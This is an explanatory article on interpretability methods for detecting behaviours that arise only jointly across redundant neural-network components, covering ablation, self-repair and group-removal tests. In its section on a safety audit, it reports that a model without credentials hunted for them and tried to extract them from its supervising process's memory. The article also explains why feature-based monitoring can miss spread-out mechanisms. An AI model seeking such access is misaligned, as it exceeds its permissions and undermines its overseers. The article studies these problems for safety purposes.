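# Detecting behavior that emerges only jointly across many individually inert components

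## How a behavior can have no single responsible component

A neural network is a computer program whose behavior comes from a very large set of numbers, adjusted step by step during training. No programmer wrote the rule a language model uses to choose "is" over "are", so finding out how it chooses requires studying the parts of the trained network. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability usually do this by switching off one part, seeing what changes, and switching it back on before testing the next.

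Removing components one at a time reveals a component's role only if the network behaves differently without it. If two components can each do a whole job alone, the network still does that job when either one is removed, so both appear to do nothing. Someone checking a model for a dangerous behavior could therefore test every component this way and miss the ones that produce it.

David Lewis's counterfactual theory of causation (1973) holds, roughly, that an effect depends on a cause if the effect would not have happened without it. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, applies a standard counterexample from philosophy to neural networks. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at the same bottle at the same moment, and the bottle shatters. Either rock alone would have shattered it, so by the counterfactual test neither rock broke it. This is called overdetermination, a term that,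 according to *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017), usually refers to causes that contribute to an effect without being necessary for it. Mueller argues that overdetermination is ordinary in neural networks, because a layer with thousands of neurons supplies thousands of simultaneous causes, and some of them are bound to have similar effects.

### The parts of a transformer

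Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token. For each token it keeps a running list of numbers called the residual stream. The list has 768 entries in GPT-2 small, a public model from 2019 that much of this research relies on. The model works through a stack of layers, and in each layer several components read the stream, compute something from it and add the result back in. Because components add to the stream instead of replacing it, a late component reads the earlier components' results mixed with everything else in the stream.

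Attention heads carry information from one token to another, such as from a sentence's subject to its verb. GPT-2 small has 144 of them. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer consists of neurons and processes each token separately. Each neuron computes a number from the stream, then adds a fixed pattern to the stream, scaled by that number.

Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. Researchers therefore train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the model's activity as a sum of a few entries, called features, from a large dictionary. Many features have a recognizable meaning. In Pythia 70M, a small model, Mueller traced a chain from features that respond to particular numbers, through features for sequences of numbers in any order, to features for increasing sequences. Here, "component" means any part that a researcher can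 alter separately, whether a neuron, a head, a whole MLP layer or a feature.

The shared stream makes joint effects possible. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) point out that the stream also carries information around every component in a transformer. Later layers receive the sum of that information and the component's output, and they generally respond to it nonlinearly. So how much one component matters can depend on what the others have written. They also prove that this dependence disappears wherever the later layers respond linearly. They then checked 129 small transformers compiled from handwritten programs. The compiler stored each variable in its own part of the stream, a separation that trained language models lack. In 99 of these transformers, the dependence was practically zero for every component.

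### Ablation, attribution and circuits

Ablation, or removal, means replacing a component's output with something else and measuring what changes. Suppose a model, given "The manager", scores "is" higher than "are". The difference between the two scores is the logit margin. A researcher runs the model on "The managers", records one attention head's output, and then runs the model on "The manager" again, substituting the recorded output for the head's own. If the margin falls, the head was carrying information about singular and plural.

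Other versions of the test substitute zero or the component's average output over many texts, and the choice can change the result. A component may never output zero, though zero is a sensible substitute for sparse-autoencoder features, which are zero when inactive. An average can also mislead. Mueller cites a pair of neurons whose joint activity always lies on a circle and whose average is the center, a state that no input produces.

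Noising replaces one component's activity in a normal run with its activity from a run on the altered input. Denoising does the reverse, restoring the component's normal activity in a run on the altered input. The two methods can lead to different conclusions about the same component, and there are formal results on which mechanisms each recovers.

Attribution methods use such measurements to divide responsibility among components, usually by giving each one a score and ranking them. A separate run for every component takes a lot of computation when there are very many, so researchers often estimate all the scores at once from gradients, the rates at which the output would change if each component's activity changed slightly.

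A circuit is a subset of components and connections that a researcher proposes as the explanation of a behavior. It is faithful if it reproduces the behavior on its own, and complete if it contains everything that contributes, including redundant parts. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a toy network to show that a circuit can be faithful without being complete. One intermediate unit needs both of its inputs, another needs only one of its two, and the output is the sum of the two units. A circuit that leaves out one of the interchangeable inputs is still fully faithful, and a search that favors small circuits will select it. Deleting that circuit from the network, however, removes only half of the behavior, because the omitted input still produces the other half.

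### A safety audit that works feature by feature

These tools have moved from research papers into the safety assessments that companies publish with their models. Anthropic's system card for its model Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) describes one example in detail. Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on a layer about two thirds of the way through the network. An automated process selected features that matched a list of worrying concepts, including deception, unsafe behavior and awareness of being tested. Anthropic then sampled transcripts from the later stages of training and flagged those in which such a feature reached the top one percent of its usual range. Software grouped the flagged transcripts, and people read the most worrying groups.

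In one of the episodes studied, a user asked the model to fix a bug and push a signed commit, but the model lacked the credentials for the commit. When it reported this, the user answered, "But you did it before!" The model then searched for credentials and eventually tried to extract them from the live memory of the process supervising it. A feature that Anthropic labels "unsafe and risky code" was active on and off throughout the episode and peaked when the model proposed reading that memory.

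Anthropic tested whether the feature had any effect by steering it, which means adding its pattern to the residual stream, or subtracting it, while the model runs. Turning the feature down reduced the credential hunting, and the model worked on the task by ordinary means. Turning it up far enough also reduced the hunting, because the model stopped, called the task unsafe and declined. For a wider set of destructive actions, Anthropic steered with a large panel of candidates, and it chose the panel's sparse-autoencoder features because their interpretations looked relevant. Vectors for emotions and for character traits such as caution had reliable effects. Anthropic ran all of these experiments on earlier versions of the model, not the released one.

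The method is a reasonable way to follow up a suspicion, and the steering result is real causal evidence about one feature. It is much weaker evidence about the features left off the panel. A feature is included if its label is suggestive, and it counts as important if steering it alone has an effect, so a mechanism spread over several features with unremarkable labels could be missed at both steps. Anthropic also tried to explain how the unwanted behaviors had changed over training, and found it hard to attribute the changes to particular representations, partly because the causal effects of individual features kept changing too. This would happen if a feature's effect depends on the state of the rest of the network, though other explanations would also fit.

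The same order of work appears elsewhere at Anthropic. In a Transformer Circuits Thread research note on sparse autoencoders, Der, Kamath and Thompson say it is typical to find a concerning transcript first and then pick out the important active features in it.

Anthropic has since changed its methods. Its *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) describes trained detectors that ran on every transcript during most of the later training, and a natural language autoencoder, which translates the activity at a token into a short description. Anthropic used the autoencoder again in the September card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Because the autoencoder describes the whole activity at a token, it is useful for behaviors in which no one feature stands out. But it only describes the activity and does not change it, and Anthropic warns that the descriptions can contain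 hallucinations and do not establish that the model is acting on what they mention.

### A definition of "individually inert"

Fix a behavior, a way of scoring it, a set of inputs and a method of removal. Write Y(R) for the average score when the components in the set R have been removed, and Y(∅) for the score of the intact model. The effect of removing R is

D(R) = Y(∅) − Y(R).

Given a small threshold e and a larger threshold t, a component i is individually inert if |D({i})| < e. A set S is a joint mechanism if every component in it is individually inert but |D(S)| > t.

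Whether a component is inert in this sense depends on the test. A head can be inert when the researcher replaces its output with an average but not when the replacement comes from another input, and it can be inert on one set of prompts but essential on another. Averaging the results over inputs can also make an active component look inert. If removing the component raises the score on half of the inputs and lowers it equally on the other half, D is zero even though the component affects the score on every input. A claim that a model's components are inert therefore means little unless it comes with the score, the inputs, the method of removal and the value of e.

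Nearly every component has some tiny effect, so it is hard to avoid using a threshold to decide which ones count as causes. This reduces effects of every size to a yes-or-no classification, and Mueller objects that the thresholds researchers use are often arbitrary.

The two thresholds can sometimes show whether the members of S interact. If S has n members and their effects add up, D(S) cannot exceed n × e in size, because each member contributes less than e. If the measured effect of removing the whole set is larger than that, the members must be interacting. A smaller effect is consistent with either addition or interaction.

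### Four toy mechanisms

Suppose four small mechanisms each score 1 when all their parts work and 0 when none do. Two simple tests can be run on each mechanism. The first removes a single part from the full set and measures how far the score falls. The second starts with every part removed, restores one, and measures how far the score rises.

| Mechanism | Effect of removing one part from the full set | Effect of restoring one part to the empty set |
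|---|---|---|
| Either of two parts suffices | 0 | 1 |
| Both of two parts are needed | 1 | 0 |
| Ten parts add 0.1 each | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Any two of four parts suffice | 0 | 0 |

When either of two parts is enough to produce the behavior, removing one leaves the score at 1, and restoring one after both have been removed brings the whole behavior back. When both parts are needed, removing one eliminates the behavior, and restoring only one has no effect. In the ten-part sum, removing one part or restoring one part changes the score by the same small amount.

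Neither single-part test detects the two-of-four mechanism. Removing one part leaves three, which is more than the behavior needs, and restoring one part when all four are absent leaves the mechanism one part short. Testing every part both ways would therefore give eight results of zero, even though the mechanism completely controls the behavior. Testing pairs works only by restoration. Restoring any two parts brings the score to 1, but removing any two leaves the other two in place and the score doesn't change, so a search by removal has to test groups of three to find an effect. A mechanism that needs any two of three parts would also escape both single-part tests.

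Chen and colleagues call the first three mechanisms in the table OR, AND and ADDER gates, and treat them as the basic building blocks of circuits. In their scheme, the two-of-four mechanism is a compound, an OR of six ANDs, one for each possible pair.

Even a single neuron can implement this. Mueller describes two neurons that feed a third whose response levels off. To illustrate with numbers, suppose the third neuron's output follows the S-shaped curve 1/(1 + exp(−x)), where x is its total input, and each active part adds 8 to x.

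With two parts and a resting input of −4, x is 12 when both parts are active, and the output is almost exactly 1. With one active, x is 4 and the output is 0.98, and with neither the output is 0.02. Removing one part lowers the output by about 0.02 and removing both lowers it by 0.98, so this is approximately the either-of-two mechanism. If only the resting input changes, to −12, both parts together give 0.98 and one alone gives 0.02, so both are needed. With four parts instead of two and the same resting input of −12, the neuron responds fully to any two of them. Whether the parts look indispensable or idle therefore depends on where the total input falls on the curve.

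Gradients do worse than removal here. In the either-of-two case, the curve is so flat at x = 12 that a gradient estimate of the effect of removing one part is about 0.00005, while the true effect, already small, is 0.02.

Steering with a strong push can expose a mechanism that the ordinary single-part tests miss. With four parts and a resting input of −12, restoring one part at its normal strength changes almost nothing, but pushing that part to twice its normal strength adds 16 and switches the neuron on. However, the push may put the network into a state that normal inputs never produce, so it cannot show by itself that the part plays any role on those inputs.

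### Redundancy, combination and small contributions

The phrase "distributed mechanism" gets used for three situations that call for different tests.

A redundant network has more parts than it needs, so removing one may have little or no effect because another does the same job. More precise measurement won't help, since the effect really is zero or close to it. According to *Representation in large language models* (2025), redundancy is ubiquitous in both biological and artificial neural networks. Mueller adds, as indirect evidence, that engineers can prune models, or train smaller ones to imitate them, without much loss of performance.

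Redundancy can also be an artifact of the test inputs. In an example from Mueller, one component detects geographical terms, another detects political terms, and both feed a unit that predicts the names of countries. The two components may look interchangeable on a narrow set of questions, but more varied questions would show that they respond to different terms.

When a behavior depends on a combination, no part is enough alone. In the both-of-two mechanism, every part is also indispensable, so removing any one of them reveals the dependence. Only a test that restores parts one at a time misses it. Chen and colleagues found that OR gates in language models typically joined backup routes for the same function, while AND gates tended to join routes for different functions that were all necessary. The two-of-four mechanism needs a combination but has parts to spare, so neither removing nor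 restoring one part at a time reveals it.

Whether a component with a small contribution counts as inert depends on the measurement threshold. In the ten-part sum, each part contributes a tenth of the total, so a threshold e below 0.1 detects all of them. If e is 0.15, all ten are individually inert, and the set meets the definition of a joint mechanism even though its parts don't interact. Lowering the threshold and collecting more data fixes this, but it may require many more inputs. Random error shrinks only with the square root of the number of inputs, so detecting an effect a tenth the size takes about a hundred times as many.

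Removing parts in pairs distinguishes the simple cases. The interaction between two parts is the effect of removing both minus the effects of removing each alone. For the either-of-two mechanism, it is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1. When both parts are needed, it is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, because removing either one already eliminates the behavior. For two members of the ten-part sum, it is 0.2 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 0. The two-of-four mechanism also gives 0 for every pair, and its interaction appears only when a third part is removed, so a pairwise interaction of zero does not prove that the parts are independent.

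Redundancy takes two forms. The two rocks may hit the bottle together, or Suzy's may hit first and shatter it, though Billy's would have broken it if she had not thrown. Philosophers call the second case preemption. Its counterpart in language models is self-repair, in which later components change their output to offset the removal of an earlier one. Mueller suggests that preemption may be easier to investigate, because once researchers have identified the active component, they can remove it and test again to find the backup. With simultaneous redundancy, they have no first component to start from.

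When Mueller wrote in 2024, it was unclear how often strict simultaneous redundancy occurs in large language models. There were known examples of preemption, but nobody had yet shown a group of components in such a model that had the same effect whether some or all of them were active. Mueller thought that several causes of one effect would more often add up, each contributing a measurable share, which would make it easier to find them by testing components one at a time. The exceptions would still matter, because Mueller argues that some types of behavior may be more prone to redundant encoding than others. A method that misses redundant causes would then systematically miss those types, even if it worked well on the rest.

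## How trained language models compensate for missing components

The best-known backup components in a language model are those GPT-2 small uses for a sentence-completion task. In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues set out to explain how the model finishes a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right next word is "Mary", the indirect object, so researchers call the task indirect object identification (IOI). On 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with an average logit margin of 3.56.

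A simple rule solves the task: list the names so far, discard any that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues traced this rule to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Some heads detect that "John" has already appeared. Others, the S-inhibition heads, carry that information to the end of the sentence, where it steers later heads away from "John". Three name movers, heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, then attend to the remaining name and copy it into the prediction. The first number is the layer and the second is the head within it, both counted from zero.

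To find the name movers, Wang and colleagues took each head's output from a similar sentence with three unrelated names and substituted it into the normal run, but only on the direct route from that head to the final scores. The change could not affect other attention heads, so the test measured only each head's direct effect on the scores. The same test revealed two heads, 10.7 and 11.10, that lower rather than raise the score of whatever name they attend to. They called these heads negative name movers and guessed that they might help the model hedge.

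Other heads started copying the name only when all three name movers were removed together. According to Vaidyanathan and colleagues, Wang's team identified these backup heads by measuring every head's direct effect again after the removal. They kept the eight heads outside the other groups that exceeded a cutoff of 2%, which they admitted was arbitrary. Four of the eight behave much like name movers, and two attend equally to both names. One favors the first "John," the wrong answer, and writes in favor of it. The last attends to the second "John" and writes against it.

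This search worked because the researchers already knew which heads were name movers and had a reason to remove them as a group. Removing heads one at a time would not have suggested this search.

The MLP layers, which the study did not otherwise examine, are a similar reason for caution. The model still performed well when any single MLP layer after the first was removed, but it could not do the task when all eleven were removed. This could reflect redundancy or the sum of eleven modest losses.

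### From one sentence pattern to ordinary text

IOI sentences are very uniform, so the backups might have been specific to that task. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) looked for backups in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They prompted it for facts, such as the sport that Honus Wagner played.

They measured each layer's importance in two ways. A layer's direct effect is the amount its output adds to the score of the model's preferred next word, with everything else held fixed. The effect of ablation is the change in that score when the layer's output is replaced with its output from a different prompt and all later layers can respond. Ablation should lower the score by at least the direct effect, because it removes both the direct effect and anything later layers would have added using the layer's output. For most prompts and layers,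 it lowered the score by less.

McGrath and colleagues then ablated one attention layer and recalculated the direct effect of every other layer. In their worked examples, attention layer 20 contributed much more when an earlier attention layer, such as layer 18, was ablated, while the remaining attention layers hardly changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when one is cut off, though they noted that the compensation was only partial. The model had been trained without dropout, a technique that encourages redundancy by switching off random parts of a network during training, so dropout does not explain the effect here.

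Whole attention layers are large things to remove. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, went down to single heads and moved to ordinary text. They ran Pythia-1B over a million tokens of its own training data, replaced each head's output in turn with its output on unrelated text, and recorded the score (the logit) of the correct next token. They defined

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect.

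Suppose a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, but removing the head lowers that logit by only 0.2. Something later in the network has made up the other 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found that this repair occurs, on average, for many heads in the later layers, in models of several families and sizes.

The repair was seldom complete. Removing a repaired head usually still hurt performance slightly, so a sensitive enough test of one component at a time will often detect a small effect. But the amount of repair varied greatly from token to token. Two heads in Pythia-410M looked repaired on average over 5,000 tokens, but on individual tokens the compensation ranged from almost nothing to more than the head had contributed, so the model sometimes did better without the head. Another head in the same model had substantial direct effects that bore no clear relation to the damage from removing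 it. Rushing and Nanda remark that a rule such as "late heads are 70% repaired" is plainly false.

Overcompensation also occurs in the IOI circuit. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced the output of head 9.6, a name mover, with its output on a three-name sentence, the margin rose by 0.47. Ranking components by single removals would therefore place this head among those that hurt the model, even though it writes the right answer.

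### Where the repair comes from

Researchers have proposed several causes of self-repair, and most of them do not involve a spare part.

The simplest is a side effect of arithmetic. Just before a transformer turns its residual stream into scores, a step called LayerNorm divides the stream by a factor S that is proportional to the stream's overall size. Late components often push in similar directions, so taking one away tends to make the stream smaller. The divisor shrinks from S to S′, and everything left in the stream then counts for more. If nothing else responds, Rushing and Nanda show, the logit changes by

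(S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in the head's direct effect.

For example, suppose the correct token has a logit of 15, the removed head contributed 0.5 of that, and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term adds 0.30 and the second subtracts 0.51, so the logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5, even though no other component has changed its output.

On the tokens where one head of Pythia-160M mattered most, replacing the head's output with its output on other text shrank LayerNorm's divisor 91% of the time. Replacing it with an average shrank the divisor 99% of the time, and replacing it with zero always did. Zeroing another head, in the last layer, sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had been helping, and only LayerNorm could have responded to that change. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling possibly accounts for 30% of self-repair.

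That share depends on which score the tester measures, however. Rescaling multiplies a logit margin by the same factor as a single logit, but margins are much smaller. A 2% increase adds 0.30 to a logit of 15 but only 0.05 to a margin of 2.57. This kind of repair therefore affects the margin between two answers much less than the logit of a single token.

In erasure, by contrast, some MLP neurons partly cancel what an earlier component wrote. If a head adds 1.0 to the correct token's score and these neurons subtract 0.4, the head's net contribution is 0.6. When the head is removed, the neurons have nothing to cancel, so the score falls by 0.6 instead of 1.0. McGrath and colleagues saw this pattern in whole MLP layers, whose negative effect weakened when they removed an attention layer. Rushing and Nanda traced it to a few neurons on any given prompt, which differed from prompt to prompt.

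In copy suppression, a related mechanism, an attention head attends to earlier words that the model is already about to predict and lowers their scores. In the IOI sentence, the name movers write "Mary" into the stream, and a head such as 10.7 then attends to "Mary" and lowers its score. Without the name movers, the stream favors "Mary" less strongly, so the head suppresses it less. McDougall and colleagues (2023), whom Rushing and Nanda cite, used this mechanism to explain part of the IOI backup behavior.

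Vaidyanathan and colleagues' measurements fit that account. In the intact model, removing head 10.7 raises the margin by 1.25 because the head suppresses the right answer. After the name movers are removed, removing head 10.7 lowers the margin by 0.27, so the head now slightly supports the right answer. Weaker suppression alone would not explain this change of sign.

The iterative-inference hypothesis is broader and more speculative. Under this hypothesis, each layer slightly improves the model's current guess, which is held in the residual stream. If a head is missing, the next layer receives a worse guess than usual and has more to correct. Self-repair would then be a by-product of how all the layers work, and no component would need to be a designated backup. Rushing and Nanda offer only preliminary evidence for this.

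A model can keep its behavior after losing a component because another component that suppressed the behavior now suppresses it less, or because the residual stream is rescaled. In either case, the model has no second copy of the mechanism, so a tester who searches for one will not find it.

### Measuring the handover

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, returned to the IOI circuit and measured how heads compensate for one another. They removed heads by setting their outputs to zero, and used 96 sentences from a single template in each of four repetitions. Removing all three name movers lowered the margin only from 2.57 to 2.29.

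Inside the model, much more had changed. The name movers' direct contribution of 2.52 to the margin was gone. The direct contribution of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68, and that of the other 133 heads rose from −0.77 to +0.39.

The backup heads account for an increase of 1.11, and the 133 heads not previously labeled as backups account for 1.17, so roughly half of the compensation among attention heads comes from outside the documented backup group. Much of that half probably comes from the two negative name movers, which are among the 133, given how sharply head 10.7 changes. LayerNorm cannot be the main cause, since scaling up a negative total would only make it more negative.

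To check that the backups' response matters, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and froze the outputs of the eight backups at their values in the intact model. This reduced the margin by a further 0.57, only about half of the rise in the backups' direct contribution, possibly because other components also compensate for the frozen heads.

The clearest sign of redundancy comes from removing both groups.

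| Heads removed | Sum of the effects of removing each alone | Effect of removing them together |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Eight backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing either group alone has an effect of about 0.3, but removing both has an effect of 1.30. That is 1.9 times the sum of the eleven single effects, whereas the effects of removing random sets of the same size were roughly additive. The result also depends on which heads are grouped. Testing only the three name movers together would have shown slightly less damage than the sum of their single effects, and no sign of a backup.

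Even with all eleven heads removed, about half of the original margin remains, and Gong and colleagues report that the model still chose the right name 71% of the time. The eleven heads are an important joint mechanism for this task, but they clearly don't account for all of the model's performance.

### Do the backup heads really take over?

Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested whether removing each of the same eight heads does more damage once the name movers are gone, as it should if the backup takes over their job. It did not for three of the four that most resemble name movers (heads 10.10, 10.1 and 9.0), whose effects changed by less than 0.02.

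| Backup head | Effect of removing it, name movers present | Effect of removing it, name movers removed |
|---|---|---|
| 10.10 (like a name mover) | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 10.1 (like a name mover) | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| 9.0 (like a name mover) | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| 10.6 (like a name mover) | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| 10.2 (attends to both names) | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| 11.9 (attends to both names) | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| 9.7 (pushes against the second "John") | 0.34 | 0.36 |
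| 11.2 (favors the first "John") | −0.36 | 0.24 |

Both papers find that the backups as a group matter more after the name movers are removed. The tripled contribution that Gong and colleagues report is a total for the group. The eight effects that Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured sum to 0.45 with the name movers present and 1.51 without them. In the comparable test by Gong and colleagues, the average effect of removing one backup rose from 0.05 to 0.10. Heads 11.2 and 10.2 account for about four fifths of the increase in the table. The one backup that Gong and colleagues describe individually, 10.6, tripled its direct contribution from 0.07 to 0.21. Of the four heads most like name movers, it is also the only one that responds in the table.

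All the attention heads in a layer read the residual stream at the same time, so a head in layer 9 cannot react to the removal of other heads in layer 9 or layer 10. Heads 9.0 and 9.7 therefore produce the same output whether or not the name movers are present. Wang and colleagues listed these two heads as backups because their criterion was a large effect after the removal, not an increase in effect.

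Heads 10.1 and 10.10 could respond to the loss of 9.6 and 9.9, so the result for them may depend on the choice of measure. Gong and colleagues reported a tripling in direct contribution, which is how strongly a head's own output favors the right name. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the total effect of removing a head, which includes the reactions of all later components. A head's output could favor "Mary" more strongly without its total effect growing, if later heads and neurons also compensate for its removal.

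The two papers also use different replacement values. Gong and colleagues replaced a head's output with zero, which removes its contribution and tends to shrink the residual stream. Vaidyanathan and colleagues used the head's output on a matched sentence with three different names. A name mover treated this way still writes at roughly its usual strength, but about people who are not in the original sentence. Later heads might respond to one replacement and not the other. Gong and colleagues repeated their search for backups with averages and with outputs drawn at random from other IOI sentences, and the search worked about as well, but they did not try matched three-name values. Neither paper measures each head both ways under both kinds of replacement, so the behavior of heads 10.1 and 10.10 remains unexplained.

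This affects anyone who uses the eight heads as an answer key. A detection method that looks for growing importance, such as Gong and colleagues' conditional co-ablation, should miss head 9.0, so missing it is not entirely a failure. Their method ranked four of the eight heads highest.

### How widely is a behavior spread?

Eleven heads out of 144 is still a fairly compact group. If most behaviors were spread thinly over a whole network, testing groups would be hopeless because there would be no small group to find. Two studies from 2026 are relevant to whether behaviors are spread this thinly, and at first their results seem to conflict.

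Keng and Sun (2026), in *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models*, gave Llama-3.1-8B two tasks based on medical records. In one, the model chose the right definition of a technical term from five options. In the other, it decided whether a word was being used as jargon. They scored every attention head and MLP layer by how well its direct contribution alone would answer the questions, then zeroed increasingly large groups of the highest-scoring ones.

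Accuracy on definitions fell from 76% to chance (20%) by the time the top 20 components had been removed. Removing random components did much less harm. Accuracy on the jargon question fell slowly, and removing the top components was no worse than removing random ones. Keng and Sun conclude that choosing definitions relies on a small set of specialized components, while recognizing jargon draws on many.

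The first half of that conclusion is better supported than the second. The model recognized jargon only 58.8% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, so it had very little accuracy to lose, and a flat line would be expected under almost any mechanism. The ranking also measures only what a component writes directly into the answer, so a component that works by supplying information to later ones could be essential and still rank near the bottom.

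Another of Keng and Sun's results makes it less likely that the information is generally spread across many components. On a materials science version of the jargon question, the direct contribution of one head, 20.10, was enough to answer 76.9% correctly, compared with 73.9% for the full model. This shows that the information can be concentrated in one head, but Keng and Sun did not report removing head 20.10 alone, so we can't conclude that the model depends on it.

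In a larger study, *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) tested six models of 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks covering language and formal, physical and social reasoning. For each task, they used gradients to estimate the importance of every MLP neuron and selected the top 0.1%. They then replaced those neurons' activity with its values on an altered version of the problem that had a different right answer, and tested the model on all the other tasks.

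Removing neurons lowered accuracy by an average of 25.9% on other tasks from the same domain and 2.5% on tasks from different domains. Removing the neurons for language tasks had the most selective effect, lowering accuracy by 20.4% on other language tasks and by less than 0.5% elsewhere. The models then made grammatical mistakes but mostly reasoned as before. Without the neurons for physical reasoning, they wrote well-formed sentences but reached wrong conclusions. Social reasoning had the smallest loss within its domain, at 7.9%, and a 2.0% loss outside it. Social reasoning could be spread more widely or have more backups, or the gradient estimates could have missed some of the neurons that matter.

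These large, specific losses come from a tiny fraction of each network, which is evidence against the idea that large models spread every function across the whole network. The results also suggest some caution about generalizing from GPT-2. When Han and colleagues ran the same analysis on a GPT-2 model, which could not do the reasoning tasks, they found a division between language and everything else but none among the three kinds of reasoning.

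A behavior can be concentrated in a small group of neurons without depending on any one of them. A model of this size has a million or more MLP neurons, so the top 0.1% includes at least a thousand, and Han and colleagues always removed them together. The resulting losses would look the same if a few of those neurons produced the whole effect, if each contributed a thousandth of it, or if many were duplicates that could be removed singly without any effect. In the last case, the ranking would also tend to leave out duplicates, because gradients underrate redundant parts.

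## Comparing the removal of a group with the removal of its members

The simplest way to tell duplicates from small contributors is to remove the components both ways, one at a time and all together. If the members of a group S act independently, removing the whole group has the same effect as the single removals added up. Any difference is the group's excess:

E(S) = D(S) − Σ D({i}), summed over the members i of S.

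Gong and colleagues prove that the effect of removing a group equals the sum of the interactions within all its subgroups, where the interaction for a subgroup of one is the effect of removing that member alone. The excess of the group's effect over the sum of its members' single effects is therefore the total of all interactions among two or more members.

For a pair, the excess is the pairwise interaction defined earlier. For the two-of-four mechanism, which pairwise removals miss, the excess is 1. Because the excess is a total, opposite interactions can cancel. For example, a group made of one either-of-two pair and one both-of-two pair has single effects of 0, 0, 1 and 1. Removing all four parts has an effect of 2, so the excess is zero even though every part interacts with another. A zero excess for a large group is therefore a reason to test its subgroups too.

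When the excess is negative, removing components one at a time has usually already shown an effect. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports the effects of removing each of the 15 pairs of six attention heads in a network that classifies sprays of particles produced in colliders. For one pair, the single effects on the logit difference sum to 2.24, but removing both heads reduces it by only 0.73. The paper calls this redundancy. This kind of redundancy does not hide a mechanism from single removals, because removing one of these heads reduces the logit difference by 1.12 on average, more than removing both.

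### Running the test

1. Fix the behavior, the score and the prompts. Score the logit margin as well as accuracy, and use the same prompts for every removal.
2. Choose the groups. With no leads, start with whole layers, or with all the heads or all the neurons in a layer. Otherwise group components that seem to do the same job, that write similar outputs, or whose weights connect them strongly. If measured effects guided the choice, run the test on fresh prompts, because a group picked for its large effect on one set will tend to look weaker on another.
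3. Choose a replacement value, and use the same one when removing a component alone and when removing it with its group.
4. Remove each member alone, then the whole group, and calculate the excess.
5. Repeat the test on random groups that match the original in size, in depth (the number of components taken from each layer) and in the damage they do to unrelated text.

The effect of removing each component alone only has to be measured once. For a model with 144 heads, testing 100 groups takes 245 passes through the prompts: one for the intact model, 144 for the individual heads and 100 for the groups.

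The replacement value matters more for a group than for one component, because its side effects add up. Setting a head's output to zero removes both the information it carries about the current input and its average output, a constant that later layers have adapted to. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, Wang (2026; not the first author of the IOI study) argues that losing this constant causes extra damage and makes heads look more important than they are. Replacing the head's output with its average preserves the constant.

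Gong and colleagues' results show how much the choice of replacement output can matter. They ranked the heads of GPT-2 small by the effect of removing each one alone, then checked how well the ranking picked out the known backup heads for the IOI task. A randomly chosen backup outranked a randomly chosen other head 60% of the time when they replaced outputs with zeros, 75% with averages and 69% with outputs from other prompts, compared with 50% by chance.

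Replacing a component's activity with its activity on another input removes only the information that differs between the two inputs, so a component that does the same thing on both will look inert. For a group, the replacements can all come from one alternative input or each from a different one. Suppose two heads always agree, both writing +1 on some inputs and both writing −1 on others. Separate draws can leave one at +1 and the other at −1, a combination that never occurs normally. Taking both values from the same input avoids this. When the replacements are random, it also helps to draw one value for each head and keep it fixed across the runs being compared, as Gong and colleagues did, so that a fresh draw cannot create a difference.

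### A fourteen-fold effect in sorting networks

*The Gradient-Causal Gap* (Ye, 2026) reports an apparently large difference between removing attention heads together and removing them one at a time. Ye trained small transformers, each with 16 attention heads and four MLP layers, to sort lists of three to seven numbers, and tested them on longer lists. An answer counted as correct only if the entire list was right. Some heads had large gradients, but replacing their output with an average had little effect. Removing one of these heads lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, while removing them together lowered it by 43.8 points.

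Ye describes this as a 14-fold amplification, which is the joint effect divided by the average single effect. That ratio is misleading, because removing ten independent components would give a ratio of 10. The right comparison is with the sum of the single effects. That sum depends on how many heads Ye removed together, which the paper doesn't state for the 43.8-point result. If Ye removed two, the sum is 6.2 points and the joint effect is about seven times that.

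The number of heads was probably higher. Ye counts 35 such heads across ten trained models, or 3.5 per model, which would make the additive prediction about 11 points and the joint effect about four times that. Ye also reports that removing only the top two causes a 25.4-point drop, which is again about four times the additive prediction if those two heads have average single effects.

The size of the effect also seems to vary a lot between models. In an earlier version of the paper, removing high-gradient components from nine sorting models had effects ranging from a 9-point gain to a 39-point loss in accuracy on lists of familiar length.

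Ye's main claim is that gradients are a poor guide to importance. In models trained to reverse a list, ranking components by gradient gave fairly similar results to ranking them by the effect of single removals (average rank correlation 0.73). In the sorting models, the average was 0.32, and one model had a correlation of −0.11. Ye's gradients measure how sensitive the model's error is to changes in a component's weights, not its activity, so the result doesn't carry over directly to the attribution methods described earlier.

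The joint removal also complicates Ye's interpretation. Ye calls the high-gradient components "Gradient Bloats" because removing any one of them does little. If removing them together lowers the score by 43.8 points, at least some of them matter, and their large gradients indicated this better than the single removals did.

### How accuracy can make an additive group look joint

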